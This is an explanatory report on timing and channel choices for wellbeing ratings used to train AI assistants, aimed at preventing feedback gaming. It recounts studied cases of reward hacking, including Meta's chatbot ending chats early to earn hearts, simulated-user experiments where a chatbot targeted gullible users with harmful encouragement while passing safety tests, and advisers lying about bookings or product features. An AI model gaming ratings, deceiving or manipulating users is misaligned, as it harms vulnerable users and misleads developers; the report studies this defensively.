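# Random, delayed and separate-channel wellbeing ratings for training AI assistants

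## Why an assistant should not see a wellbeing rating coming

An AI assistant is built on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a vast quantity of text how to continue a piece of writing. Developers then train the model further to shape how helpful, cautious or warm its replies are, and for that they need a way to measure which replies are good. They have mostly paid annotators to compare replies, but increasingly they also use feedback from users, such as thumbs-up clicks. A wellbeing rating is a user's own numerical report of how they feel or how their life is going. Scoring an assistant with these ratings would reward it for leaving people better off.

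People's answers also change with things that have little to do with how their life is going. A compliment or a warm goodbye from the assistant can raise the rating someone gives a minute later, and training on that rating then rewards the assistant for such behaviour. Behaviour that raises a rating without raising the wellbeing it is meant to measure is called feedback gaming. The remedies considered here all change how the developer collects the rating. The developer can wait before asking, ask at random moments, hide which conversations count, or ask through a channel the assistant cannot affect. Hardly anyone has trained an assistant on such ratings, so the case for these remedies relies on related evidence, starting with what happened when companies trained chatbots on simpler kinds of user feedback.

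### From a rating to a reward

In reinforcement learning, the assistant produces a reply, the training system gives it a numerical score (the reward), and an update to the network makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. It does not require the assistant to understand what the score stands for or to plan anything.

Users rate far too few replies for a developer to score each one this way, so a second model usually stands in for them. The developer gathers transcripts that carry a rating and fits a reward model, which predicts the rating from the transcript. Its predictions then serve as the reward, including on conversations that nobody rated. In symbols, if r(x, y) is the predicted rating for reply y in conversation x, training looks for the assistant that maximises

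average of r(x, y) − β × (distance from the starting model),

where the second term, with a weight β that the developer chooses, keeps the assistant from drifting too far from where it began.

An assistant can "see a rating coming" if anything in the conversation predicts the rating, such as an on-screen question about the user's mood or a message from the user saying they have to go. If people habitually rate at certain moments, the reward model will score replies that resemble those moments highly, and the assistant will drift towards such replies even if it has never observed a rating. Hiding the ratings from the assistant is therefore not enough, and they also must not cluster at particular moments.

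### Momentary mood and life evaluation

There are two broad kinds of wellbeing rating. One measures momentary mood, which can shift within minutes. The other is a life evaluation, a person's overall judgment of their life, often given as a number from 0 to 10. The two can differ. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give the examples of a woman in labour, who may be in great pain and extremely happy, and a smoker who enjoys the cigarette but disdains the habit. They also cite psychological research showing that people habituate, so a short-term gain may not last. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) raise the concern that features that make an assistant engaging at first may likewise fail to sustain wellbeing, or may even undermine it. Trials that compare mood with later wellbeing can test this.

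Asking for a life evaluation instead of a mood rating helps less than it seems to. People who have to sum up their lives on the spot answer from whatever comes to mind, which probably depends on their mood. After twenty minutes of encouragement, they may feel that more of their life is going well. Mood can therefore affect a life evaluation too, though presumably less than it affects an answer about mood itself. This reasoning doesn't establish the size of the effect, but even a small one could matter in training, because optimisation favours whatever is easiest to change. Cheering someone up is possible in every conversation, while improving their life is slow and mostly outside a chatbot's control.

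### Meta's heart reactions

The clearest record of this kind of gaming in a production system comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot on "love reactions", the heart emoji users can attach to a reply by pressing and holding it. A heart shows approval of a single message, which is much less than a wellbeing rating. But it is an in-conversation rating, given during a chat or as it ends, and people gave hearts at predictable moments.

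Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. The team preferred hearts to thumbs-up clicks partly because hearts correlated more strongly with whether a new user was still active in the second week. They assembled a million examples from production traffic, raising the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to estimate, from up to ten turns of conversation, the chance that a heart would follow. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score on a fixed set of prompts predicted the live heart rate very well, with a correlation of 0.95.

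They then trained three model variants, which are versions of an assistant that a company assigns to users at random. All three had the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each variant answered at least a million prompts in the live test.

| Variant | Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
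|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The statistical evidence for the 28% rise is strong. The evidence for the 9.7% rise is weaker (p = 0.034), particularly because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though Meta randomised by user.

Users tended to leave a heart as they wrapped up a chat, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The aggressive variant began ending conversations before users had finished. When one user typed gibberish, it wished them well and said goodbye, and it did so again after each further line of gibberish. Both heart-trained variants also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A chatbot trained this way can both anticipate when people will rate and bring that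 moment about by ending the conversation.

Still, the farewells probably accounted for only a small part of the gain. If "bye" messages were still twice as likely to earn a heart in the live test, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would lift the overall heart rate by only about 2%, compared with the 28% Meta observed. Han and colleagues believe that most of the change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. A needless goodbye is easy to spot, but the hearts don't show whether the extra cheer helped those users or only lifted their mood for a minute.

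A second Meta team was more critical of such signals in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes fifteen successive versions of the model behind the company's user-created AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict hearts, thumbs-up clicks, written feedback and whether the user would carry on chatting within ten minutes, and concluded that these models were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. One reason was an "ending bias". Users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good-nights are common, so the predictor learned to favour flattery. Users also tended to skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and save it for the final answer, so the predictor learned to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. It also gave too much weight to how satisfied the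 user had sounded in earlier turns, and too little to the reply it was scoring.

Nie and colleagues kept two of the signals, but only to help rank candidate replies, the best of which became examples for supervised training. The main reward came from trained annotators. The team was optimising for engagement rather than wellbeing, and it describes its analysis of the user signals as small in scale. Still, the same timing pattern appeared in another product with a different kind of click, which suggests that the Meta AI result was not specific to the heart button.

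### Simulated users and the vulnerable few

An assistant can pick up on who is rating it as well as when. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on this. It used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model of the period, and had language models play the users and supply the feedback. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by, for example, drink or theft. Some simulated users were "gameable", meaning they gave good feedback when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour. The chatbot had background notes hinting that these users were gullible or over-dependent. The other users gave sensible feedback.

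Even when only 2% of users gave feedback that could be gamed, the chatbot learned to identify those users and encourage them, while behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. Using another model to filter the training data helped in some settings but caused problems in others. One booking assistant had learned to lie about failed bookings. With the filter, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking.

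No real person took part, and the paper concedes that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. But the experiment does show that an average can hide the harm. A developer who looked at the mean rating, or at a standard safety test, would have seen nothing wrong.

In a follow-up two years later, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) found that whether larger models exploited gameable users more or less depended on the setting. They trained eleven models of between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters in three settings adapted from the earlier work, with half the simulated users gameable. The training was on-policy, meaning each model learned only from replies it had just produced. They measured exploitation by how much more harmful a model's replies were to gameable users than to the rest. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited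 gameable users less (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation). Larger models exploited them more when users asked a general chatbot for advice about a risky step (+0.81) or asked it political questions (+0.72).

The cues in each setting partly explain this. In the therapy setting, the chatbot was given a therapist's role and an explicit description of the user's vulnerability, and larger models responded to both with more care. In the advice setting, the only cue was a validation-seeking style of writing, which larger models were better at noticing and catering to. Earlier safety training also gave some protection. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it exploited users in the therapy setting about as much as the smallest chat models did. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the protection to on-policy training, which uses the model's own replies, because if a model almost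 never produces a harmful reply, there is nothing harmful to reinforce. They argue that training on replies from other sources would bypass this protection. They infer this from how the methods work, and 14 billion parameters is small by current standards, so neither the protection nor its failures will necessarily carry over to the largest models.

The finding about writing style is a problem for wellbeing ratings because a developer can hide a user's profile from the assistant but not the user's own messages. Williams and colleagues note that paid annotators are harder to game because the model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it. Wellbeing ratings lack that protection, since only the user can report how they feel, and the assistant may have a great deal of information about the user.

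### Four things an assistant can exploit

These cases suggest four weaknesses in a rating scheme. Each needs a different remedy, so a scheme can fix one without fixing the others.

An assistant that can predict when a wellbeing rating will come may be able to raise it by changing only the replies just before it. If an app always asks for a rating after the last of forty replies, one flattering reply at the end may be enough to lift the score. This takes little effort and is hard to notice. Random prompts, which ask for a rating at a moment drawn by chance, make this harder because the assistant can't tell which replies will come just before a rating. To raise its score by lifting the user's mood, it would have to keep the user's spirits up all the time. That is harder to do and easier to notice, but training could still encourage it, so random timing weakens the incentive but doesn't remove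 it. The assistant must also be unable to influence whether a prompt reaches the user at a given moment. If prompts appear only while the app is open, an assistant can improve its odds of a high rating by keeping people in the app when they are happy and letting them go when they are not.

Even a randomly timed prompt can arrive ten seconds after the assistant compliments the user, and the rating will then reflect the compliment. The last-contact effect is the part of a rating that comes from mood left over from the most recent chat. Developers can reduce it with a delayed rating, which they request hours, days or weeks after the conversation it is meant to score. The delay lets that mood fade and lets the user find out whether the advice was any good. Developers also have to allow for later chats, because a user who is asked on Friday about Monday's conversation may have spent Friday morning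 talking to the same assistant.

An assistant can still game a delayed rating by changing the user in a way that outlasts the delay, such as by creating dependence or altering their standards. Williams and colleagues report that some researchers expect manipulation to be worst when training optimises over long horizons. In exploratory runs, they lengthened the horizon to as many as ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two. They attributed this to unstable training and expected manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improved. Delaying the rating therefore removes the easiest form of gaming, but with a strong enough optimiser it could reward lasting influence over the user.

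If the assistant asks for the rating, it can choose the wording, remark on how well things have been going, or ask only people who seem content. A separate channel is a way of asking that the assistant can neither see nor influence. A text message or survey email might qualify, but an email does not if the assistant is a personal agent with access to the user's inbox. Having someone other than the developer ask the question goes further. *AI Wellbeing Dashboard*, by amandango, describes a tool that lets people record how an AI product affected them and publishes the totals on an independent site. However, the tool collects ratings after each interaction, so the assistant is still the last influence on users before they answer, even though it doesn't control the channel.

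An assistant that could tell rated conversations from unrated ones could behave well only in the rated ones. Developers can prevent this by choosing the rated conversations at random, ideally after they have ended, and not telling the assistant which were chosen. Nothing in the text can then predict the choice. Secrecy is less effective at preventing the assistant from targeting particular users. Even if it does not know who will be asked for a rating, it can notice who responds well to flattery and flatter them in every conversation in case one is rated. The targeting in the simulations relied on such signs of susceptibility, which would have remained however secret the sample was.

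Each of these measures reduces the information the developer gets. People ignore messages that arrive later or from an unfamiliar sender, which lowers the response probability (the chance that a user who is asked gives a rating). Attribution, which means tracing a rating to a particular conversation, behaviour or model version, is also harder when the rating comes a week late. The heart button had neither problem, which partly explains why companies use buttons.

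### The proposal to ask days or weeks later

Anderson and colleagues make the most direct published case for delay. They want providers to offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that aims at long-term wellbeing instead of approval in the next turn. To measure long-term wellbeing, they propose opt-in follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation. They say developers should first use the answers to evaluate assistants, and train on them only where they have been validated. For evaluation, they suggest established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, along with outcomes specific to the user's decision, such as whether the user came to regret it.

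They start from what they call a credit-assignment problem. The outcomes that matter arrive late and are hard to observe, so training relies on plentiful signals such as engagement. They give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply once, but over several weeks the same reply can put off an honest look at the situation, and no rating of a single turn will penalise it.

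Developers could bring later outcomes into training in three ways, each needing more resources than the last. They could score each reply for behaviour that psychology links to wellbeing, such as helping the user to tolerate uncertainty. They could train a model to predict a conversation's eventual outcome from its early part, and use the predictions to fill in missing rewards. Or they could compare whole conversations by how they turned out, which requires collecting outcome reports over time. Meta's experience is a reason for caution with the second option. A model that predicts next month's regret from today's transcript is still a reward model scoring a transcript, so it will pick up any superficial feature that happens to correlate with good reports.

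The objection raised in the paper is that such measurement is too noisy and intrusive to train on. Follow-up answers may be biased, sparse and specific to one area of life, and collecting them at scale could turn into surveillance. Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement is difficult. They reply that the current alternative, optimising for engagement and retention, also shapes people's lives, without any audit, and that follow-ups can be voluntary, minimal and protective of privacy.

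This answers the complaint about intrusion better than the one about noise. Engagement is a flawed target, but that does not show that a delayed rating carries enough information to train on. Engagement is also not the only alternative. A developer can rely mainly on trained annotators, as Nie and colleagues did, although annotators cannot report how a stranger's month went. Making follow-ups voluntary may also increase the bias, because the people who agree to them are unlikely to be typical. The better answer to the noise objection is the paper's proposal to use the ratings for evaluation before training. Evaluation needs only enough ratings to compare two versions of an assistant, and it would show how noisy the ratings are before anyone trained on them.

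As of December 2026, there seems to be no public account of an assistant trained on delayed wellbeing ratings. The nearest statement comes from OpenAI. In August 2025, after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable, it wrote that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measurement of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". That last part is about measurement and doesn't mention wellbeing ratings or training on them. At Meta, Han and colleagues warned that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model than hearts, and left retention and trust to future work.

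## How long to wait before asking

If a developer asks for a wellbeing rating too soon after a chat, the answer mostly reflects the mood the chat left behind. If the developer waits too long, any good the chat did will have faded among the effects of everything else that has happened to the user since. A simple model helps to find the range between these extremes and to identify what a developer would have to measure before setting a delay with much confidence.

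### A model with two half-lives

Suppose that a chat affects a user's later rating in two ways. It brings a lasting benefit of L points, perhaps because it helped to solve a problem, and this benefit halves every g days. It also lifts the user's mood by b points, and this boost halves every h hours. After a delay d,

rating = the user's usual level + L × 2^(−d/g) + b × 2^(−d/h) + noise.

The noise term covers everything else that affects a rating, such as a poor night's sleep or a pay rise. The developer wants to reward L, but flattery and warm goodbyes mostly raise b.

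To illustrate, we use a scale from 0 to 10 and guess that b is 1 point, h is 2 hours, L is 0.2 points and g is 7 days. These values describe a chat that cheers people up much more than it helps them.

| Time since the chat | Mood boost left | Benefit left | Boost as a share of the whole effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.20 | 83% |
| 5 hours | 0.18 | 0.20 | 47% |
| 12 hours | 0.016 | 0.19 | 8% |
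| 24 hours | 0.0002 | 0.18 | 0.1% |
| 7 days | about 0 | 0.10 | about 0% |
| 14 days | about 0 | 0.05 | about 0% |

Nearly all the gain from waiting comes in the first day. After that the boost is gone, and waiting longer only shrinks the benefit. The number of ratings needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so asking after 14 days takes about 13 times as many ratings as asking after one day, even before allowing for people who no longer answer.

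These figures depend heavily on h. If the boost halved every 12 hours instead of every two, a quarter of it would remain after a day and would still outweigh the benefit. The boost can also be negative. Someone who spends twenty minutes discussing a painful subject may feel worse for the rest of the evening, and an early rating would then penalise the assistant for a useful conversation.

### The last chat sets the clock

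Users may talk to the assistant again before the developer asks about an earlier chat. Suppose the developer asks 24 hours after Monday's chat, but the user chatted again an hour before the prompt. The new chat adds a boost of 0.71 points, about four times what remains of Monday's benefit. The last-contact effect therefore depends on the time since the user last talked to the assistant, however long ago the rated chat took place.

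Training would still reward flattery even if the fresh boost came from a different conversation. The same version of the assistant usually produced both conversations, and if it flatters people in one, it probably flatters them in the next. The boost would raise the rating for Monday's transcript, and training would reinforce the flattery in it.

If a developer kept only the ratings from users who had stayed away for a day or more, the data would exclude daily users, for whom dependence is the greatest worry. The filter would also allow a new kind of feedback gaming. If an assistant tended to keep unhappy users chatting, the developer would discard their low ratings and the average would rise.

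It seems safer to keep every rating, record how long ago the user last chatted, and estimate how the score changes as that gap grows. This estimate can still be biased, because people choose when to chat. Someone who opens the app mainly on bad days will give low ratings at short gaps, whatever the assistant said. Drawing the delay at random makes part of the gap random, which improves the estimate.

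### What trials show about fading mood

No published trial seems to have measured how fast the lift in wellbeing from a chat fades over the following hours, so the two-hour half-life remains an assumption. Two large British trials narrow the possibilities a little and suggest that the lasting benefit of a typical chat is small.

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 UK residents chat with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Participants in eight of the nine groups discussed their health, career or relationships, and those in the ninth discussed hobbies. The team measured wellbeing before the chat, straight afterwards, and two to three weeks later, combining standard questionnaires into one score. About 95% of participants returned for the last measurement.

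At the follow-up, 76% of the people in the advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 60% in the hobby group. Straight after the chat, wellbeing in the advice groups was 0.09 units lower than in the hobby group (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). Two to three weeks later the difference was 0.02 units, and the interval included zero. Training on the immediate scores would have taught the assistant to steer people away from their problems and towards their hobbies. Training on the later scores would have removed that incentive, though those scores showed no benefit from the advice either.

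The brief lift people got from talking about hobbies had also gone by the follow-up. This barely narrows down h, because no readings were taken between the conversations and the follow-up. A mood boost that halves every two hours and one that halves every two days would both have fallen below 1% of their original size after two weeks.

Small differences between versions of the chatbot were still measurable at the follow-up. Participants' wellbeing was 0.05 units higher when the chatbot had access to personal details and questionnaire answers than when it did not (interval 0.01 to 0.08), though they were still no better off than the hobby group. A delayed measure can therefore detect a modest change in how an assistant works, at least with about two thousand participants and a nearly complete response, which few products could expect.

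The same follow-up shows how a delayed question can measure the person instead of the chat. On a five-point scale, participants who had followed the advice rated its effect on how they felt roughly one point higher than those who had not. The gap was just as large among people who had only discussed their hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better afterwards. A reward model trained on such ratings might learn to recognise motivated users.

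Repeated conversations are closer to how people use an assistant. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They created five versions of Llama-3.1-70B using a steering vector, which adjusts the model's internal activity to turn a trait up or down. The versions ranged from cold and formal to a warm, "relationship-seeking" one that joked, simulated feelings and expressed interest in the user. They also randomised whether people discussed personal or political topics.

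Participants reported their mood just before and just after each conversation. The relationship-seeking versions left people's mood 2.53 points better on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones did. After a month, the team found no discernible gain in psychosocial health. Emotional health, which combined measures of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, differed by 0.00 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.05). Social health, which covered loneliness and social connection, differed by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10).

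On a scale from 0 to 10, that mood lift is about a quarter of a point, well below the 1 point assumed for b. It is the difference between a warm assistant and a cold one, not the effect of chatting itself. Only differences between assistants matter for training, because a boost that every version provides cannot favour any of them. The assumed L of 0.2 may also be too high. If warmth does nothing for long-term wellbeing, an immediate rating would reward it only for its effect on mood. Waiting would remove that false signal, but might leave very little true signal to train on.

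The trial also showed a slower fading, over many sessions. Participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones at the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. They had tired somewhat of the relationship-seeking versions and grown to like the others more. Waiting a few days after a chat to ask for a rating does not remove the effect of novelty if the user only joined last week, so a developer needs ratings from long-standing users as well as new ones.

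### Waiting until the user knows how things turned out

Apart from the problem of mood, a user who rates a chat immediately doesn't yet know whether the advice was any good. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens to ratings when people act on what an assistant tells them. They analysed over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An automated classifier flagged chats with "disempowerment potential", meaning that the chat could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values.

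Users gave the flagged chats a thumbs-up more often than the average chat. But the share of positive ratings fell well below average when the transcript contained signs that the user had already acted against their own values, typically by sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. Some of these users wrote that they had regretted the message instantly, or that it didn't sound like them.

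This fits the idea that ratings drop once people have lived with the consequences, but it is weak evidence for it. The study compares ratings of different conversations, not earlier and later ratings from the same person. It can detect regret only if the user returned to the same chat and expressed it. The comparison is also partly circular, because the classifier often used expressions of regret as one of its signs, and people who express regret will naturally give worse ratings. Anthropic adds in its summary that people who leave feedback may not be typical users and tend to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad.

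Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, set out the theory behind the pattern and tested a remedy. A user who rates advice on the spot has to predict how it will turn out, and the prediction depends on what the assistant has just told them. In simplified form, the immediate rating is

the value of the outcome, averaged over what the user believes about the world after the chat.

An assistant can raise this average by helping the user to choose well or by making the user's beliefs rosier. Once the user has seen the outcome, the rating becomes

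the value of the outcome, given how the world actually is.

The chat still affects this second quantity by shaping what the user decides to do. But false hope no longer raises the rating by itself, and it usually lowers the rating by leading to worse decisions.

Waiting for real consequences is slow, and letting people suffer bad ones for the sake of training data would be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate them, using a method called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. A language model predicts what the user would do after the chat and what would happen next, and the evaluator sees this prediction before giving a rating. The simulation can be wrong, but the assistant cannot bias the errors in its favour as long as the simulation does not draw on the assistant's claims.

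They tested this by training small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as shopping advisers. The adviser could see each product's features, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger model played the customers, supplied the ratings and simulated the outcomes. True utility was scored as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase lacked a feature the customer needed. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

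With immediate ratings, customer satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. One adviser told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the televisions on offer had that resolution, when neither did. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and true utility rose together, and the adviser said that none of the televisions was suitable. Tests with restaurant recommendations and course advice gave similar results.

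Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to try two versions of the adviser in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether the product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again. They could also return the product, which the team counted as regret.

| Adviser trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
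|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before participants saw the outcome, their ratings were almost the same for an adviser that misled people as for one that served them well. This is the most direct experimental support for asking later, but the outcome appeared moments after the purchase, so the experiment shows the value of knowing the result and doesn't test the effect of waiting. The researchers also gave participants the requirement to shop for, and participants never had to live with the television.

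Wellbeing would be much harder to simulate. A simulator can look up whether a screen has 8K resolution, but a language model would have to guess how a stranger will feel a month after leaving a partner. The theory also assumes that the user's preferences are fixed. If a chat changes what the user wants or expects, the rating after the outcome will change too, and asking in hindsight does not prevent that.

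When to ask about real outcomes depends on the task, since a job application may take two months to resolve and a recipe takes an hour. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, use later emails to time the question. Their browser extension, BITE, asks for a rating after a chat on one of nine topics, such as travel or shopping. It then monitors the user's Gmail for a message on the same topic that shares enough words with the chat. If a user has asked for holiday ideas and a booking confirmation arrives, BITE shows the original exchange again and asks whether the user would now rate it differently.

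Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them twice, once immediately and again an average of 44 hours later. Trust changed in 40 of these pairs of ratings and fell in 32 of them (p = 0.045). When ratings of accuracy and clarity changed, they also mostly fell. One participant had confidently passed on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy to colleagues, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer existed.

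The direction of these changes matches Liang and colleagues' theory, but eight people are too few for firm conclusions. The drop in trust would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing five kinds of rating, and 69% of the recorded chats concerned homework. None of the ratings measured wellbeing. The study also had no comparison group that rated the answers again without waiting for an event, so the drop in trust could come from the outcome, the passage of time, or looking at the answer again. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that being in a study may have made people more critical.

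Event triggers also have weaknesses. A booking confirmation arrives before the holiday, when the user can't yet know whether the destination was a good choice. Advice that leads to nothing may never trigger a question, even though wasted effort is also an outcome. An assistant that can send or sort email could also affect whether the question is triggered.

### Influence that outlasts the delay

Waiting removes only the effects that fade before the user gives a rating. Suppose that, besides the benefit and the mood boost, a chat makes the user a little more dependent on the assistant. This dependence initially adds 0.1 points to later ratings, and its effect halves every 90 days. After one day, dependence adds 0.10 points and the benefit adds 0.18. After 14 days, dependence still adds 0.09 points, but the benefit adds only 0.05. In this example, a longer wait makes matters worse because it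 shifts the reward towards whatever fades most slowly, whether or not that is good for the user.

Recent trials show that changes of this sort occur. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot at all. Participants with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Those with the sycophantic chatbot, which affirmed whatever they thought, consistently felt better after talking to it than those with the other chatbots did after their conversations.

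By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among users of the neutral chatbot. They were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), although they spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that feeling effortlessly understood by a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. Their statistical analysis supports this explanation but does not prove it, because they did not separately manipulate how well understood people felt.

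This partly supports delayed ratings. Asking users about their social lives at the end of the week would have given the sycophantic version a lower score, while asking about their mood after each chat would have given it a higher one. But a different question could give the opposite result. If asked how much the assistant had improved their lives, users who now found it almost as understanding as their friends might well rate it higher than before. Users may also prefer an assistant that has this effect on them. In a separate experiment by the same team, 500 people tried all three chatbots, and 55% chose to keep using the sycophantic one.

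Kirk and colleagues found something similar with warmth. Relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot increased people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points out of 100, and their sadness when conversations ended by 6 points. The team classified 23% of participants as coming to want the chatbot more while liking it less. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

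Timing also matters because users can become dependent on the assistant. A dependent user who has gone several days without it may give a low rating partly because they miss it. One who has just returned may give a high rating partly out of relief, and the assistant would then get credit for meeting a need it helped create.

This influence also builds up over many conversations. In a parallel trial where each person talked to the chatbot only once, Kirk and colleagues found no significant effect on the desire for AI companionship a month later. A rating attached to one chat may therefore miss a change that took twenty chats to produce. Some effects could take longer still. Myra Cheng, a co-author of the sycophancy trials, worries in a Stanford University article (2026) that flattering advice will erode people's ability to handle uncomfortable situations, a prediction that a three-week trial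 could hardly test.

False beliefs can last just as long. Sharma and colleagues found an exception to the drop in thumbs-up ratings among people who had acted. Users who had taken on false beliefs, including elaborate conspiracy theories, and appeared to act on them still rated their chats more favourably than average, and most expressed no regret. Asking these users again a month later would not help unless something had changed their minds.

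An assistant can lead people only so far. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised models affect people over time, cites an experiment in which people were less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice when it came with poor reasons. This gives people some protection against clumsy influence, but training on ratings would select for influence that succeeds.

### A rule for choosing the delay

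A developer can start by deciding how much leftover mood is tolerable. If the boost may be at most a fraction f of the benefit, the shortest acceptable delay is

d = log₂(b / (f × L)) ÷ (1/h − 1/g),

with both half-lives in hours. The formula applies when mood fades faster than the benefit, and the clock starts at the user's last chat of any kind. With the earlier values for b, L and g, and a limit of 1%, the delay depends on h as follows.

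| Half-life of the mood boost | Shortest delay | Benefit left by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 18 hours | 0.19 |
| 12 hours | 4.8 days | 0.12 |
| 24 hours | 10.5 days | 0.07 |

The necessary wait ranges from under a day to a week and a half, so it is worth running a pilot study to measure h. The developer could randomly assign paid volunteers to an ordinary version of the assistant or a deliberately flattering one, then ask randomly chosen groups for a rating after an hour, six hours, a day, three days or a week. The volunteers would agree not to use any chatbot in between. As the mood boost fades, the difference in ratings between the two versions should shrink and then level off. The shortest safe delay is the point where it levels off. Any remaining difference could be real benefit or lasting influence, and the pilot could not distinguish between them.

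Until someone runs such a pilot, three days after the last chat is a reasonable default time to ask for a general wellbeing rating. Even if the mood boost halves only every 12 hours, after three days it will be down to about a tenth of the benefit, and about three quarters of the benefit will remain. Waiting three days requires about 50% more ratings than asking after one day. Three days would be too short if the boost halved only once a day, because it would still be almost as large as the benefit.

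If the chat concerned a particular decision, the developer should also wait until the user can know how it turned out, even if that takes months. Otherwise the developer has little reason to wait much longer than a week, since each further week halves the benefit and quadruples the number of ratings required. For people who never go three days without a chat, the developer should keep the ratings but subtract the boost expected for the time since their last chat, using the pilot to estimate it separately for each version of the assistant.

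## Asking at random moments and hiding which conversations are rated

If a developer always asks for a wellbeing rating three days after a chat, the assistant can easily predict when the question will come. When someone chats on Monday, an assistant that knows the date can be especially charming to them on Thursday morning, before the developer asks for the rating. Asking at random times and hiding which conversations are rated prevents the easiest kinds of gaming. Some gaming is still possible, and simple arithmetic shows how much.

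### Four kinds of schedule

Psychologists have long used experience sampling, also called ecological momentary assessment, to ask people about their feelings during daily life. Participants typically answer the same few questions on a phone several times a day. The schedules fall into four types.

| Schedule | Example | Can anyone predict the next prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed times | 10 am, 2 pm and 6 pm | Yes, with a clock |
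| Random times within windows | One prompt at a random moment in each four-hour window | Partly |
| Fully random times | Every waking minute has the same small chance | No, beyond the average rate |
| Tied to events | Straight after a chat or a meal | Yes, by seeing or causing the event |

Windows spread the prompts over the day, but they make the timing partly predictable. At the start of a four-hour window, the chance that the prompt will arrive in the next half hour is 1 in 8. If it hasn't arrived after three and a half hours, it must arrive in the last half hour. After it arrives, there won't be another until the next window opens. If a user complains about a survey at 10.15 and the next window opens at noon, the assistant can infer that no other prompt will arrive before then. A rule of exactly one prompt a day has the same flaw, because it amounts to one long window.

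If prompts come at fully random times, past prompts don't help predict future ones. To average four prompts over a 16-hour day, a developer would give each minute a 1 in 240 chance of a prompt, regardless of earlier prompts. The drawback is that prompts would bunch together, with none on about 2% of days and eight or more on about 5%. This hardly matters for a wellbeing rating that most users might give once a month.

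Asking for a rating at the end of a chat ties the request to an event the assistant can cause, as Meta found when its chatbot began saying goodbye too early.

### Whether repeated questions change the answers

People may also answer differently because someone keeps asking. Psychologists call this measurement reactivity, and *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* separates two forms. The questions may change people's feelings or behaviour by making them watch themselves more closely, or they may change only how people report their feelings. *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior* lists several ways reporting can change: people may shift their standards, reinterpret what counts, or get tired of answering.

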